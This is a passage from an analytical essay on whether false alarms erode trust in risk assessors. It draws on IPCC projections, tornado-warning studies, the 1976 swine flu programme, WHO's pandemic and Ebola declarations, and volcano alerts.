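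The volume on physical science projected that the sea would rise 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. This range included the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of mountain glaciers and surface melting on the ice sheets. It left out any acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets into the sea, although observers had recently seen parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than in the models. According to Brysse and colleagues, the volume's writers considered estimating this contribution with simpler methods, but the relevant studies had not yet passed peer review. They also considered presenting their range as a probable lower bound. In the end they assumed that the flow would stay roughly constant, and said so in the report.

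The glacier error hurt the IPCC far more than the sea-level range did. Newspapers around the world reported it, and critics called on the chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, to resign. He stayed, but the IPCC and the United Nations asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The IPCC then changed its management and its rules on conflicts of interest, and adopted a procedure for correcting errors. Other scientists, including Michael Oppenheimer, one of Brysse's co-authors, criticised the sea-level range, but it led to no comparable inquiry. Several scientists who had worked on the range later told O'Reilly that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had.

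This pattern fits the common claim, but the two errors differed in more than direction. The glacier date was a careless mistake that broke the IPCC's own rules, while the sea-level range was a deliberate choice that its authors disclosed. A better test would compare the glacier date with an equally careless statement that the glaciers were safe. The glacier story also broke only two months after the stolen emails appeared online, which made matters worse. No one has shown that the sea-level range was wrong, because it refers to the end of the century. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres, but those may prove too high.

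The IPCC has since found a way to show the danger without claiming to know its size. Its 2021 report gave likely ranges for sea-level rise by 2100 from 0.28 to 1.01 metres, depending on emissions. These are not strictly comparable with the 2007 figures, since the starting dates and emissions scenarios differ. In its chart of future sea level, the IPCC also drew a separate dashed curve for unlikely but very damaging ice-sheet processes that it could not rule out, and stated its low confidence in projecting them. This is close to what Betz recommends. It also suggests that the 2007 report could have given the possibility more prominence even without a reliable estimate.

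### Later checks on the projections

Checks since 2020 give less support to a general bias. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and his colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did once the team allowed for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences. They found no systematic tendency to predict too much or too little warming.

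Plaisance (2025), in *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, reports a similar result from two Tulane University researchers who compared the IPCC's mid-1990s projections with three decades of satellite data. According to heise online's *Climate change*, the IPCC's most likely figure was a rise of 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9. But the IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1. The total was nearly right partly because errors cancelled out. Brysse and colleagues would expect the ice-sheet error to be an underestimate.

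Not all recent projections err that way. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo found that regional projections agreed, within the margin of error, with satellite measurements from 2007 to 2022 across 96% of the ocean's area. For the part of the rise that comes from added water, such as melted ice, the projections tended to be too high. In *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6*, Gregory, Kopp and colleagues (2023) report that the median projections in the IPCC's 2013 and 2021 reports agree well. If the 2013 report had badly understated the rise, one might have expected the 2021 report to raise the median.

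These checks mostly concern central estimates over a few decades, so they provide little evidence on whether assessors understate the chance of extreme outcomes, as Shanklin, Harris and the critics of the 2007 range complained. A projection can be accurate about the most likely rise in sea level and still give readers too little idea of what would happen if an ice sheet collapsed.

### Rewards for alarm

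Scientists also have reasons to exaggerate. Journalists prefer a frightening story, and a researcher who appears in the news may find it easier to raise money. The climatologist Stephen Schneider described the temptation to "offer up scary scenarios" and leave out doubts to get media coverage. Critics of climate science often quote the remark as a confession, but Schneider went on to say he hoped scientists would be both effective and honest.

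Grandjean concedes that some journals, and more often the mass media, prefer alarming results. He thinks the opposite problem is larger, because researchers and funders keep returning to hazards they already know. In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency listed 13 widely produced chemicals that urgently needed study. From 2000 to 2009, 78 journals mentioned these chemicals 352 times in total and lead 8,926 times. Extending the search to 2011 made little difference. A study of lead uses established methods and is easy to review, so a funding agency runs little risk in paying for it. But these figures show only which subjects scientists choose, not whether journals would rather publish studies that find harm than studies that find none.

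If journals do have that preference, the 5% standard can make hazards look worse than they are. In the rat study at the start of this section, the chemical gave cancer to 5% of the dosed animals, but the result was significant only if at least five of the 50, or 10%, became ill. Any study of that size that detected the hazard would therefore report at least double the true risk. If the nine in ten studies that missed the hazard stayed unpublished, an assessor who read every published paper would overestimate the danger of this chemical, and would not learn of other harmful chemicals whose only studies had missed the effect.

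## What false alarms do to public trust

Scientists who hold back warnings for fear of crying wolf assume that false alarms make people less likely to believe or respond to later warnings. If this cry-wolf effect is large, the threshold for warning the public should be higher.

Most measurements of the effect of false alarms come from American tornado warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and soon learn whether each was correct. The National Weather Service issues a warning when a tornado has formed or seems imminent. It counts the warning as a false alarm if it cannot confirm a tornado in the warned area while the warning is in effect. The share of warnings that are false alarms, called the false alarm ratio, is about three-quarters nationally. It varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people respond less to warnings where it is higher.

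### Evidence from tornado warnings

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for factors such as tornado strength and the length of advance warning, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio (roughly the gap between an average area and one with a higher ratio than five areas in six) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period reduced tornado deaths by 4% to 11%. They also estimated that the harm from extra false alarms roughly cancelled out the benefit of earlier warnings, so the Weather Service could not have saved lives just by changing how readily it issued warnings.

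These effects are substantial, but Simmons and Sutter inferred from casualties that people had ignored warnings. Areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the analysis did not capture. If their emergency services are slower, for example, more people will die there for reasons unrelated to trust.

In a large regional survey reported in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues found that people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. The researchers also compared the answers with the Weather Service's records and found that people's impressions of accuracy partly reflected the warnings and tornadoes they had experienced. Both false alarms and missed warnings lowered trust, so a forecaster who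 withholds a warning to protect the agency's credibility may damage it anyway. But what people say about a hypothetical warning may differ from what they do when a tornado is coming.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people by telephone about real warnings. They completed 804 interviews after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, each within about a month of the event. Respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time). About 65% chose 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings were false in most areas. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how frequent its residents thought false alarms were.

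However, the actual false alarm ratio did predict how residents behaved. When it was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a person took any protective action were about 18% lower. In a county where half the residents would otherwise have acted, 45% would act. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

This pattern is odd, because the villagers in the fable ignore the boy only after they notice that he lies. People may learn from experience without being able to put a number on it. But the pattern may also be due to some other difference between counties that varied with the ratio. The ratio had only 17 values, one for each county, so the 804 interviews are much weaker evidence about its effect than their number suggests. The analysis also left out the strength of the tornado. Residents of Riley County in Kansas had just had a violent one, while residents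 of Denver had had a false alarm. If more people sheltered in Kansas, the reason may be the tornado's strength rather than their trust in earlier warnings. Only 11% of the households in the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

*Cry Wolf Effect?*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado alerts. It used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016. On average, participants estimated the local false alarm ratio at 39%, when it was about 87%. Their estimates had almost no correlation with the actual figures (about 0.01). The actual ratio did not predict whether people reported acting on a past tornado alert. People who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to report having acted, with odds about 0.8% higher for each additional percentage point in their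 estimate.

About 58% of participants agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, although 44% agreed that they would be more critical of it. They reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, but not more anger.

### Why the tornado studies conflict

If the published margins of error are right, chance alone is unlikely to explain why the two survey studies of past behaviour disagree. In Trainor and colleagues' telephone survey, the odds of acting were 6% to 29% lower (95% range) when the false-alarm ratio was 10 points higher. Lim and colleagues analysed their surveys in two pairs. For the same difference in the ratio, one pair rules out a reduction of more than about 3%, and the other a reduction of more than about 6%. But the telephone survey's margin should probably be wider because it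 covered so few counties, and a wider margin would remove much of the conflict.

The online surveys have different weaknesses. The average participant's county had about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so one correct warning in place of a false one would have lowered the county's false alarm ratio by about 8 percentage points. A ratio that depends so heavily on luck is a poor measure of how reliable the warnings seemed to residents, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Participants also had to remember what they did at some unspecified time in the past.

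The study found that people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act, but this is weak evidence that false alarms are harmless. Participants who called false alarms frequent did not rate warnings as less accurate, perhaps because many were thinking of the number of false alarms they had heard, when the researchers wanted to know the proportion of warnings that were false. Someone who follows every weather bulletin will hear about more false alarms than someone who ignores the news, and will probably also be quicker to take shelter.

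Simmons and Sutter provide the best evidence that false alarms affect how people respond to tornado warnings, because their study covers 19 years and does not rely on people's memories. Even the effect they estimate is limited. People in areas with frequent false alarms are somewhat more likely to die in a tornado, but they have not stopped listening to warnings altogether. According to Trainor and colleagues' review, most earlier research found no cry-wolf effect for hurricanes, tornadoes or floods.

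### Laboratory experiments

In experiments, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned people of painful shocks that he then cancelled. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* (2024), his 1984 book reported that each false alarm made the warnings less credible.

In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) gave online participants forecasts for ten simulated seasons and let them spend points on protection against extreme weather. Participants whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not the forecast contained a warning, because they stopped trusting forecasts of safe seasons. Missed warnings can therefore damage credibility too, but they make people more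 cautious rather than less.

Heeding warnings and ignoring them can both be sensible, depending on how often the warnings are correct. Suppose that moving a car away from a river costs its owner $20 in lost time and saves $100 if the river floods. If half of all flood warnings are correct, moving the car saves an average of $50 per warning, which is more than the $20 cost. If nine in ten are false, it saves an average of $10, and the owner is better off leaving the car. Discounting warnings is a mistake only when people do it more than the record of false alarms justifies.

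People may even discount warnings too little for false alarms. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee measured how much laboratory subjects would pay for warning signals with different error rates. When the bad event was unlikely, false alarms reduced what subjects would pay by less than the added cost of those alarms justified.

A forecaster can also state the probability of harm, so that people do not have to guess it from past alarms. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which people were more likely to trust and follow winter-weather warnings that included a probability. Lim and colleagues report that additional false alarms had only a moderate effect in this research, and that lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance.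 If this holds outside the laboratory, a weather service could gain more trust by publishing probabilities than by withholding its more doubtful warnings.

### How people judge the person who warned

An assessor's personal reputation can suffer even if the public keeps responding to warnings. In one experiment in *Crying wolf*, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus emerging within three years. They could recommend a $10 billion vaccine, which would prevent all the harm if the virus emerged and waste the money if it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous, so both averages leaned towards warning. Their concern about being blamed for the warning averaged 4.12 if they were named and 2.90 if they were anonymous.

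People worry more about being blamed for a warning when the harm is unlikely. In another experiment, 539 Americans imagined warning of a storm. For some, the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for the rest, it had a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was about the same. Those who imagined the unlikely storm feared more blame and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. In a similar study, 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe risk from AI than for warning of a likely but smaller one.

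The fear of false alarms has some basis. Caviola and colleagues found that people considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the harm did not occur. Judges and lawyers showed the same outcome bias. But this experiment only compared correct warnings with false alarms. Researchers would also have to compare false alarms with silence before a disaster to support the common claim about assessors.

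When the harm did not occur, participants found the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warner had specified its low probability. They were judging an imagined situation, though, and could see exactly what the warner had said. Newspapers might leave out a real assessor's estimate of 5%.

A stated probability also lets others check an assessor's record. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet recommends scoring the predictions that a person or movement makes over time, so that alarmists cannot excuse any number of false alarms by saying that each harm was improbable. If an assessor warns of 100 unrelated hazards and correctly gives each a 5% chance, there is a 36% chance that none of the first 20 will occur, so a critic who mocks the assessor at that point has little evidence. The chance that none of the 100 will occur is only 0.6%, so if none did, the critic would have good reason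 to think the assessor exaggerates.

### Admitting uncertainty

Assessors often cannot give a single probability, and how they describe their uncertainty can affect trust before anyone knows the outcome. *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (De Witte, 2019) describes an experiment by Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and their colleagues with 1,174 American adults. Some participants read only that scientists expected global warming to raise the sea by about 4 feet over the next century. Others also read a worst case, or both a best case of 1 foot and a worst case of 7 feet. The share reporting high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who read both extremes than among those who read only the central estimate.

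Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the effects of sea-level rise worse in unpredictable ways. This cancelled the benefit of giving a range, and the share with high trust fell to 4.9 points below its level among those who read only the central estimate. The pattern was similar across education levels and political parties. These shifts are modest, and groups of a few hundred people can differ by several points through chance alone.

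The result complicates Betz's advice that scientists should say openly when they do not know something. The statement about storm surges was true, and an official deciding where to build a sea wall would want to hear it, but an assessor who cares only about being trusted would be tempted to leave it out. It may be better to explain what scientists can say about the unknown part, such as how high past surges have been, though the experiment did not test this.

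### From local warnings to rare global ones

The way people respond to tornado warnings may be a poor guide to how they respond to warnings of rare events. JungKyu Rhys Lim, who led the 2016 surveys, made this point to Nautilus about Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State. Carnation lies downstream of a dam that is unlikely to fail, but a failure could flood the town with a 30-foot wave. In July 2020 a siren and a recorded message told residents that the dam had failed. A crew working on the system had set it off by accident, and seven more false alarms followed within four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time, but nobody joined him. Collienne Becker, who had tried to flee the first time, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But the director of the town's senior centre said the experience had left it better prepared.

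Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 also divided people. In a later survey, at least one respondent said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more likely to take precautions next time. In both places, the error came from the operation of the alarm, not from a mistaken estimate of the danger. Carnation's residents had good reason to distrust the siren, but they learned nothing about how well engineers had judged the dam. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, advises agencies to explain such errors, because people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually still respond to the next warning.

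A warning about a global catastrophe is also harder to learn from than a tornado warning. Suppose an assessor gives a pandemic a 5% chance of starting in the next three years, and none starts. This outcome had a 95% chance if the assessor was right, and a 99.5% chance if the assessor had exaggerated tenfold and the true risk was 0.5%. Since it was very likely in either case, it should barely change anyone's trust. People may lose trust anyway, because they lack a longer record to go by and, as the experiments on outcome bias suggest, they judge the warning by its result.

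The precautions also differ in scale. A family that takes shelter for half an hour loses little, which may be why the tornado surveys found relief and no increase in anger. A government that spends $10 billion on an unused vaccine gives its opponents a reason to attack whoever recommended it, so the tornado surveys may understate how much a costly false alarm damages an assessor's reputation. But governments have scientific advisers who can examine the reasons for a warning, so they don't need to rely as much as households do on whether the last one came true.

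Researchers also know little about whether distrust spreads from one hazard to another. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the State University of New York at Albany, told Nautilus that people who get too many missing-person alerts on their phones may turn alerts off and then miss one about a deadly tornado. A false alarm about a pandemic might make people doubt a later warning about a different danger, even if it comes from scientists uninvolved in the first. The tornado studies don't show whether this happens, because they measured responses to a single hazard and, in most cases, a single agency.

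## How agencies behave after a costly false alarm

Even if the public forgives a false alarm, it may still affect how the agency behaves. Writers often explain a missed warning by saying that the agency waited too long because critics had attacked it for an earlier false alarm. Records usually show whether the earlier alarm was false and who attacked the agency for it. But whether the attacks made the agency slower to warn is a question about motives, which writers often answer from the order of events alone.

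### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976, influenza broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most of the sick had the strain then circulating worldwide. In mid-February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a different virus in samples from several soldiers, one of whom had died. This virus had lived almost entirely in pigs since the 1920s, but it was related to the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

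*Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) describes 13 patients, including the man who died. Investigators interviewed nine of them, and none had been near pigs. Blood tests suggested that about 230 recruits had caught the virus. The virus could therefore spread between people, and few Americans under 50 had any immunity to it. But the last of the 13 patients entered hospital on 9 February, and laboratories never isolated the virus from anyone outside the base.

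*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) is the fullest account of the government's response. Neustadt, a political scientist, and Fineberg, a physician, interviewed the participants at the request of Joseph Califano, the health secretary who inherited the programme. On 9 March, CDC staff discussed what would happen to the agency. If a pandemic came, people would be angry that they could not get vaccinated in time. If it did not come, one of them recalled, people would accuse the agency of wasting money and "crying wolf". The staff decided that their duty to prevent disease left them no choice.

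The next day the CDC consulted its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody stated a figure. Russell Alexander, of the University of Washington, was reluctant to inject 200 million people without stronger evidence. He asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. The committee did not answer him. It agreed that companies should make the vaccine and officials should plan how to give it.

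David Sencer, the CDC's director, treated these as a single decision. In a memo completed on 13 March, he described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommended immunising the whole population of 213 million within three months. He called it a "go or no go" choice because manufacturers had to arrange their supply of eggs within two weeks. That deadline applied to making the vaccine, and the government could have decided later whether to use it. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He presented as certain a risk that most of the experts had put at 20% or less five days earlier.

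On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked a group of scientists at the White House whether to go ahead. All raised their hands, and nobody spoke when he asked for objections. One later regretted not advising him to wait until the threat was clearly real. Alexander was not there because the officials who drew up the list had not proposed him. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

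Vaccination did not begin until 1 October, partly because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers until Congress made the government responsible for claims. By 16 December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Officials then suspended the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death. Early figures suggested that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times as likely, with a risk of about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and about 1 in 2 million for death. For 40 million people, those rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* (Iskander, Strikas and colleagues, 2013) reports that later research confirmed the link.

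The pandemic never came, and the vaccine cannot explain why, because the virus had disappeared from Fort Dix about eight months before the first public vaccinations. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner count the episode as one of only four confirmed regulatory false positives.

### Who paid for the false alarm

Sencer lost his job in February 1977. Califano said publicly that the CDC needed renewal after ten years under one director. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, officials had also concluded that swine flu had made Sencer less effective. The news leaked while he was presenting evidence at a televised meeting about the vaccine, so journalists assumed that Califano had just sacked him for the programme. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health who had championed the programme, also left, but the incoming Carter administration would almost certainly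 have replaced him anyway. Ford had lost the November election, though swine flu was not much of an issue in the campaign.

The CDC's reputation also suffered. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that it had been almost the last federal agency that journalists trusted, and that it had now "lost its innocence". Critics complained about the mistaken warning, but also about the vaccine's side effect, the delays and the promises that the government could not keep. If the vaccine had been harmless and on time, the same false alarm might have harmed Sencer and the CDC much less.

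### Was the decision reasonable when Ford made it?

Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, maintain that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC laboratory that identified the virus, is more neutral in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, writing that in March 1976 there was no evidence either way about whether a pandemic would occur. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised both the CDC and President Ford, still defends vaccinating people immediately.

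Their case is strong if the alternative was to do nothing. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans, and vaccinating everyone beforehand would have saved half of them. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, the programme would have saved 500 lives on average. At the rate estimated later, vaccinating 213 million people would have killed about 107. Vaccination would therefore have saved more people than it killed, on average, even at the lowest probability in the committee's range and for a pandemic far milder than that of 1918.

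But Alexander had raised another option, which was to make the vaccine and give it only if the virus returned. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 2% and the delay would have reduced the expected number of lives saved by a fifth, from 500 to 400. Expected deaths from the side effect would also have dropped, from 107 to about 2. The two policies then come out almost equal, with a net saving of 393 lives for immediate vaccination and 398 for stockpiling. If the chance was 20%, immediate vaccination is clearly better, with a net saving of about 4,900 lives compared with about 4,000. Nobody at the meeting asked the experts whether they meant 2% or 20%, although the choice between the policies depended heavily on the answer.

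The value of a stockpile also depended on how quickly the country could have used it. CDC staff thought vaccinating from one would be too slow, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus within days. The programme's record gives some support to this view. In the second week of November it vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that pace it would have needed 33 weeks to reach everyone. But few people hurry to get vaccinated against a disease that nobody has. State officials who doubted the need for the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and finished vaccinating within two months if swine flu had reappeared, but nobody tested either estimate.

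The case for waiting also grew stronger during 1976, because by the end of July there had been no new case anywhere in the world for about six months. The reasons for Ford's decision in March therefore do not justify starting to vaccinate in October. Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that the government should have manufactured the vaccine at once and then waited for a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

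Most officials in 1976 were more afraid of doing nothing than of acting, although the common claim about false alarms would predict hesitation. Mathews said that nobody could face the voters after a pandemic and explain that the odds had seemed too low to justify the money. One of Sencer's colleagues imagined the public learning that the government had made a vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". A participant in the White House discussions called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head", because it would leak if Ford rejected it. Inaction is usually hard to trace to anyone unless there was a written warning. If a pandemic had come, reporters would have known exactly who had read the memo and turned it down.

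### What the CDC did next

Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that when the CDC next proposed something new in preventive medicine, people would accuse it of crying wolf. Some evidence supports this prediction. When the government asked Congress in 1978 to authorise a small influenza vaccination programme, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

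The agency became more modest in its recommendations. In March 1977 it recommended that private companies make vaccine only for people at high risk. When another strain, known as Russian flu, spread from the Soviet Union later that year, officials discussed it at meetings open to the press and again proposed vaccinating only high-risk groups. They may have learned from 1976, or they may have limited the proposal because Russian flu was mild and killed few healthy people, in which case a less cautious agency would have given the same advice.

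The CDC continued to warn about pandemics. According to Iskander and colleagues, it led the work on the first American pandemic plan, released in 1978. It also ran a federal vaccination programme that bought 3.4 million doses for one winter and 2.4 million for the next. The programme ended after 1980 for lack of money. The damage to the agency's standing and the change in its procedures are well documented, but these accounts do not identify a later hazard that the CDC kept quiet about because of swine flu.

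### From the 2009 pandemic to Ebola

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, is a stronger candidate. In June 2009 it declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza virus. Governments ordered vaccine for large parts of their populations, but most cases were mild. According to Inside Story, two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, complained that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic shortly before the declaration, dropping the requirement that the virus be completely novel and cause widespread, severe disease. WHO's formal pandemic phases measured how far a virus had spread, but until May 2009 a page on its website also referred to enormous numbers of deaths.

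In June 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. It also criticised WHO for not disclosing its advisers' possible links to drug companies. A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote *The Swine Flu Affair*, reported to WHO in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but criticised WHO for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret and for having no consistent way to describe severity.

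The 2009 swine flu warning was only partly a false alarm, because there was a pandemic. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. WHO was right about the spread, but its critics had a better case about how it communicated the danger.

In March 2014 Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola, a virus that often kills about half of those it infects. At the end of the month the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the geographical spread unprecedented, and a WHO spokesman replied that the outbreak was still relatively small. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000.

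The criticism of 2009 could plausibly have contributed to the delay. Margaret Chan led WHO on both occasions. Keiji Fukuda, who had defended the organisation at a Council of Europe hearing in 2010, was its assistant director-general for health security in 2014. Officials who had been accused of causing panic might well have wanted more evidence the second time.

The panel that reviewed WHO's response, chaired by Barbara Stocking, reported in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. It mainly found that warnings from experienced staff either did not reach senior leaders or did not convince them, and that WHO was slow to make decisions and reluctant to challenge governments. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press show officials worrying in June 2014 that a declaration could anger the affected countries, damage their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO had also cut its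 emergency staff after a budget shortfall. These problems could have delayed the declaration even without the 2009 pandemic.

WHO's other decisions give mixed evidence about how blame affected it. In May 2014, three months before it acted on Ebola, it declared an international emergency over polio, so criticism had not made it unwilling to use the power. But polio was a familiar disease that WHO had long been trying to eradicate, and nobody was likely to call it an imaginary threat. In February 2016, WHO declared an emergency over birth defects that scientists suspected, but had not yet proved, were caused by the Zika virus. It may have acted faster then because it had been blamed for the Ebola delay, just as blame for a false alarm may have slowed it in 2014. Both explanations are inferences from the order of events, and they are about equally well supported.

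### Mammoth Lakes and Nevado del Ruiz

Mammoth Lakes is a ski resort in California beside Long Valley Caldera, a large volcanic basin. Four strong earthquakes shook the area in May 1980, and surveyors later found that the ground had risen. In May 1982 the US Geological Survey (USGS) issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of its three grades of warning. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story just ahead of a holiday weekend, before the USGS had briefed local officials. Business owners blamed the agency for lost visitors and falling property prices, though the earthquakes and a national recession probably also kept buyers away. The county built a second road out of town, now called Mammoth Scenic Loop, as an escape route, but the volcano has not erupted.

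The USGS first abolished the two lower grades and kept only a formal "hazard warning" for serious danger, which left it without an official way to express mild concern. In 1991 it returned to graded alerts for Long Valley, this time linking each level to particular measurements and to what its own staff would do, and it later replaced the scheme's letters with colours. David Hill, who led the monitoring of the caldera for many years, helped write these plans. The connection between blame and changed behaviour is firmer here than for WHO because the USGS redesigned the alert system that had caused the trouble. But there has been no eruption, so nobody knows whether the experience would have made the agency slower to warn of one.

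The Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz had been restless for about a year when it erupted on the night of 13 November 1985. In October, geologists had presented a map showing that mudflows could reach the town of Armero, but some local leaders and newspapers had dismissed it as alarmist. Ash fell on the town on the afternoon of 13 November while officials discussed whether to evacuate. The eruption came shortly after 9 p.m. and melted part of the summit's ice, causing a mudflow that took more than two hours to reach Armero. About 23,000 people died, although safe ground was within walking distance for many of them.

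The volcanologist Barry Voight reconstructed these decisions in a 1990 study and concluded that the authorities had put off evacuating until the last minute because they were unwilling to accept the economic losses and political damage of a false alarm. A storm also disrupted communications, and a week earlier guerrillas had seized the supreme court in Bogotá, which distracted the national government.

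Voight's study is good evidence that fear of a false alarm can lead to deaths, but it does not show that officials learned this fear from an earlier mistake at Ruiz. They could know how an unnecessary evacuation would harm them without having been through a false alarm of their own. The geologists had done much of their job by drawing the map, and the reluctance that mattered most was among the people who had to act on it.

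### What graded alerts can and cannot do

An assessor with only one level of warning has to use the same threshold for every precaution. If evacuating a town costs 100 units and would prevent a net loss of 900, the formula in the first section says to evacuate when the chance of an eruption exceeds 10%. If keeping buses ready costs 1 unit and would prevent a net loss of 99, that is worth doing above 1%. When the chance is 4%, a single warning set at 10% would not be issued, so the buses would not be ready. If it were set at 1%, the town would be evacuated too soon. With two levels, the assessor could issue the lower warning, and the town could ready the buses without evacuating.

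Levels also make it easier to change course. If the government had agreed in March 1976 to manufacture the vaccine but give it only after a second outbreak, officials would not have had to admit a mistake when no second outbreak occurred. Ford had announced the whole programme at once, so stopping it meant reversing a presidential promise.

But people may react to a low level as if it were a high one. The Mammoth Lakes notice was the mildest the USGS could issue, and it still caused an uproar. The scale must also measure what people care about. In 2009, some governments' vaccine contracts took effect when WHO's six-phase pandemic scale reached its top phase. Because the phases tracked only the spread of the virus, a mild pandemic could set off preparations for a severe one.

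Some hazards also strike before the alert level has been raised. Mount Ontake in Japan was at the lowest of five alert levels when it erupted in September 2014 and killed about 60 hikers. A low level can then do harm by reassuring people. The same danger arose before the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy.

Adding an alert level also doesn't remove the reluctance to declare the level that has serious consequences. The Stocking panel recommended giving WHO an intermediate alert below a full international emergency, which might have drawn attention to Ebola in the spring of 2014. Someone would still have had to decide when to declare the full emergency, knowing that the affected governments would object. At Armero, a colour-coded scale could have shown officials that the danger was rising, but evacuating nearly 30,000 people would have been just as expensive if the volcano had not erupted.

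## The European Environment Agency's count of mistaken regulation

Of the 88 cases of mistaken precaution that critics had alleged, Hansen and Tickner confirmed only the 1976 swine flu programme and three others. If governments make this mistake so rarely, fear of it is a poor reason for an assessor to withhold a warning. But the figure depends on how the researchers found the 88 cases and what they counted as a mistake.

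### Why the first report had no false positives

The European Environment Agency, an advisory body of the European Union, published the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* in 2001. It argued for the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a plausible threat of serious harm without waiting for proof. All 14 case studies, including those on asbestos and sulphur dioxide, were about hazards that governments had tackled too late. The editors noticed the imbalance and invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary. According to Hansen and Tickner, no suitable examples emerged.

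This is weaker evidence than it sounds. By 2001 critics of regulation had published several books of alleged examples, so the editors did not have to rely on companies for them. Companies may also have seen little point in helping with a report whose conclusions they expected to dislike.

Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, published in 2013, fills the gap. In the volume's introduction, the European Environment Agency concludes that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". But nobody had searched for missed hazards in the way that Hansen and Tickner searched for false positives. The next nine chapters deal with missed hazards because the editor and the agency's advisers chose those topics to illustrate that kind of error, so the chapters cannot show how common it is.

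### Collecting and judging the 88 cases

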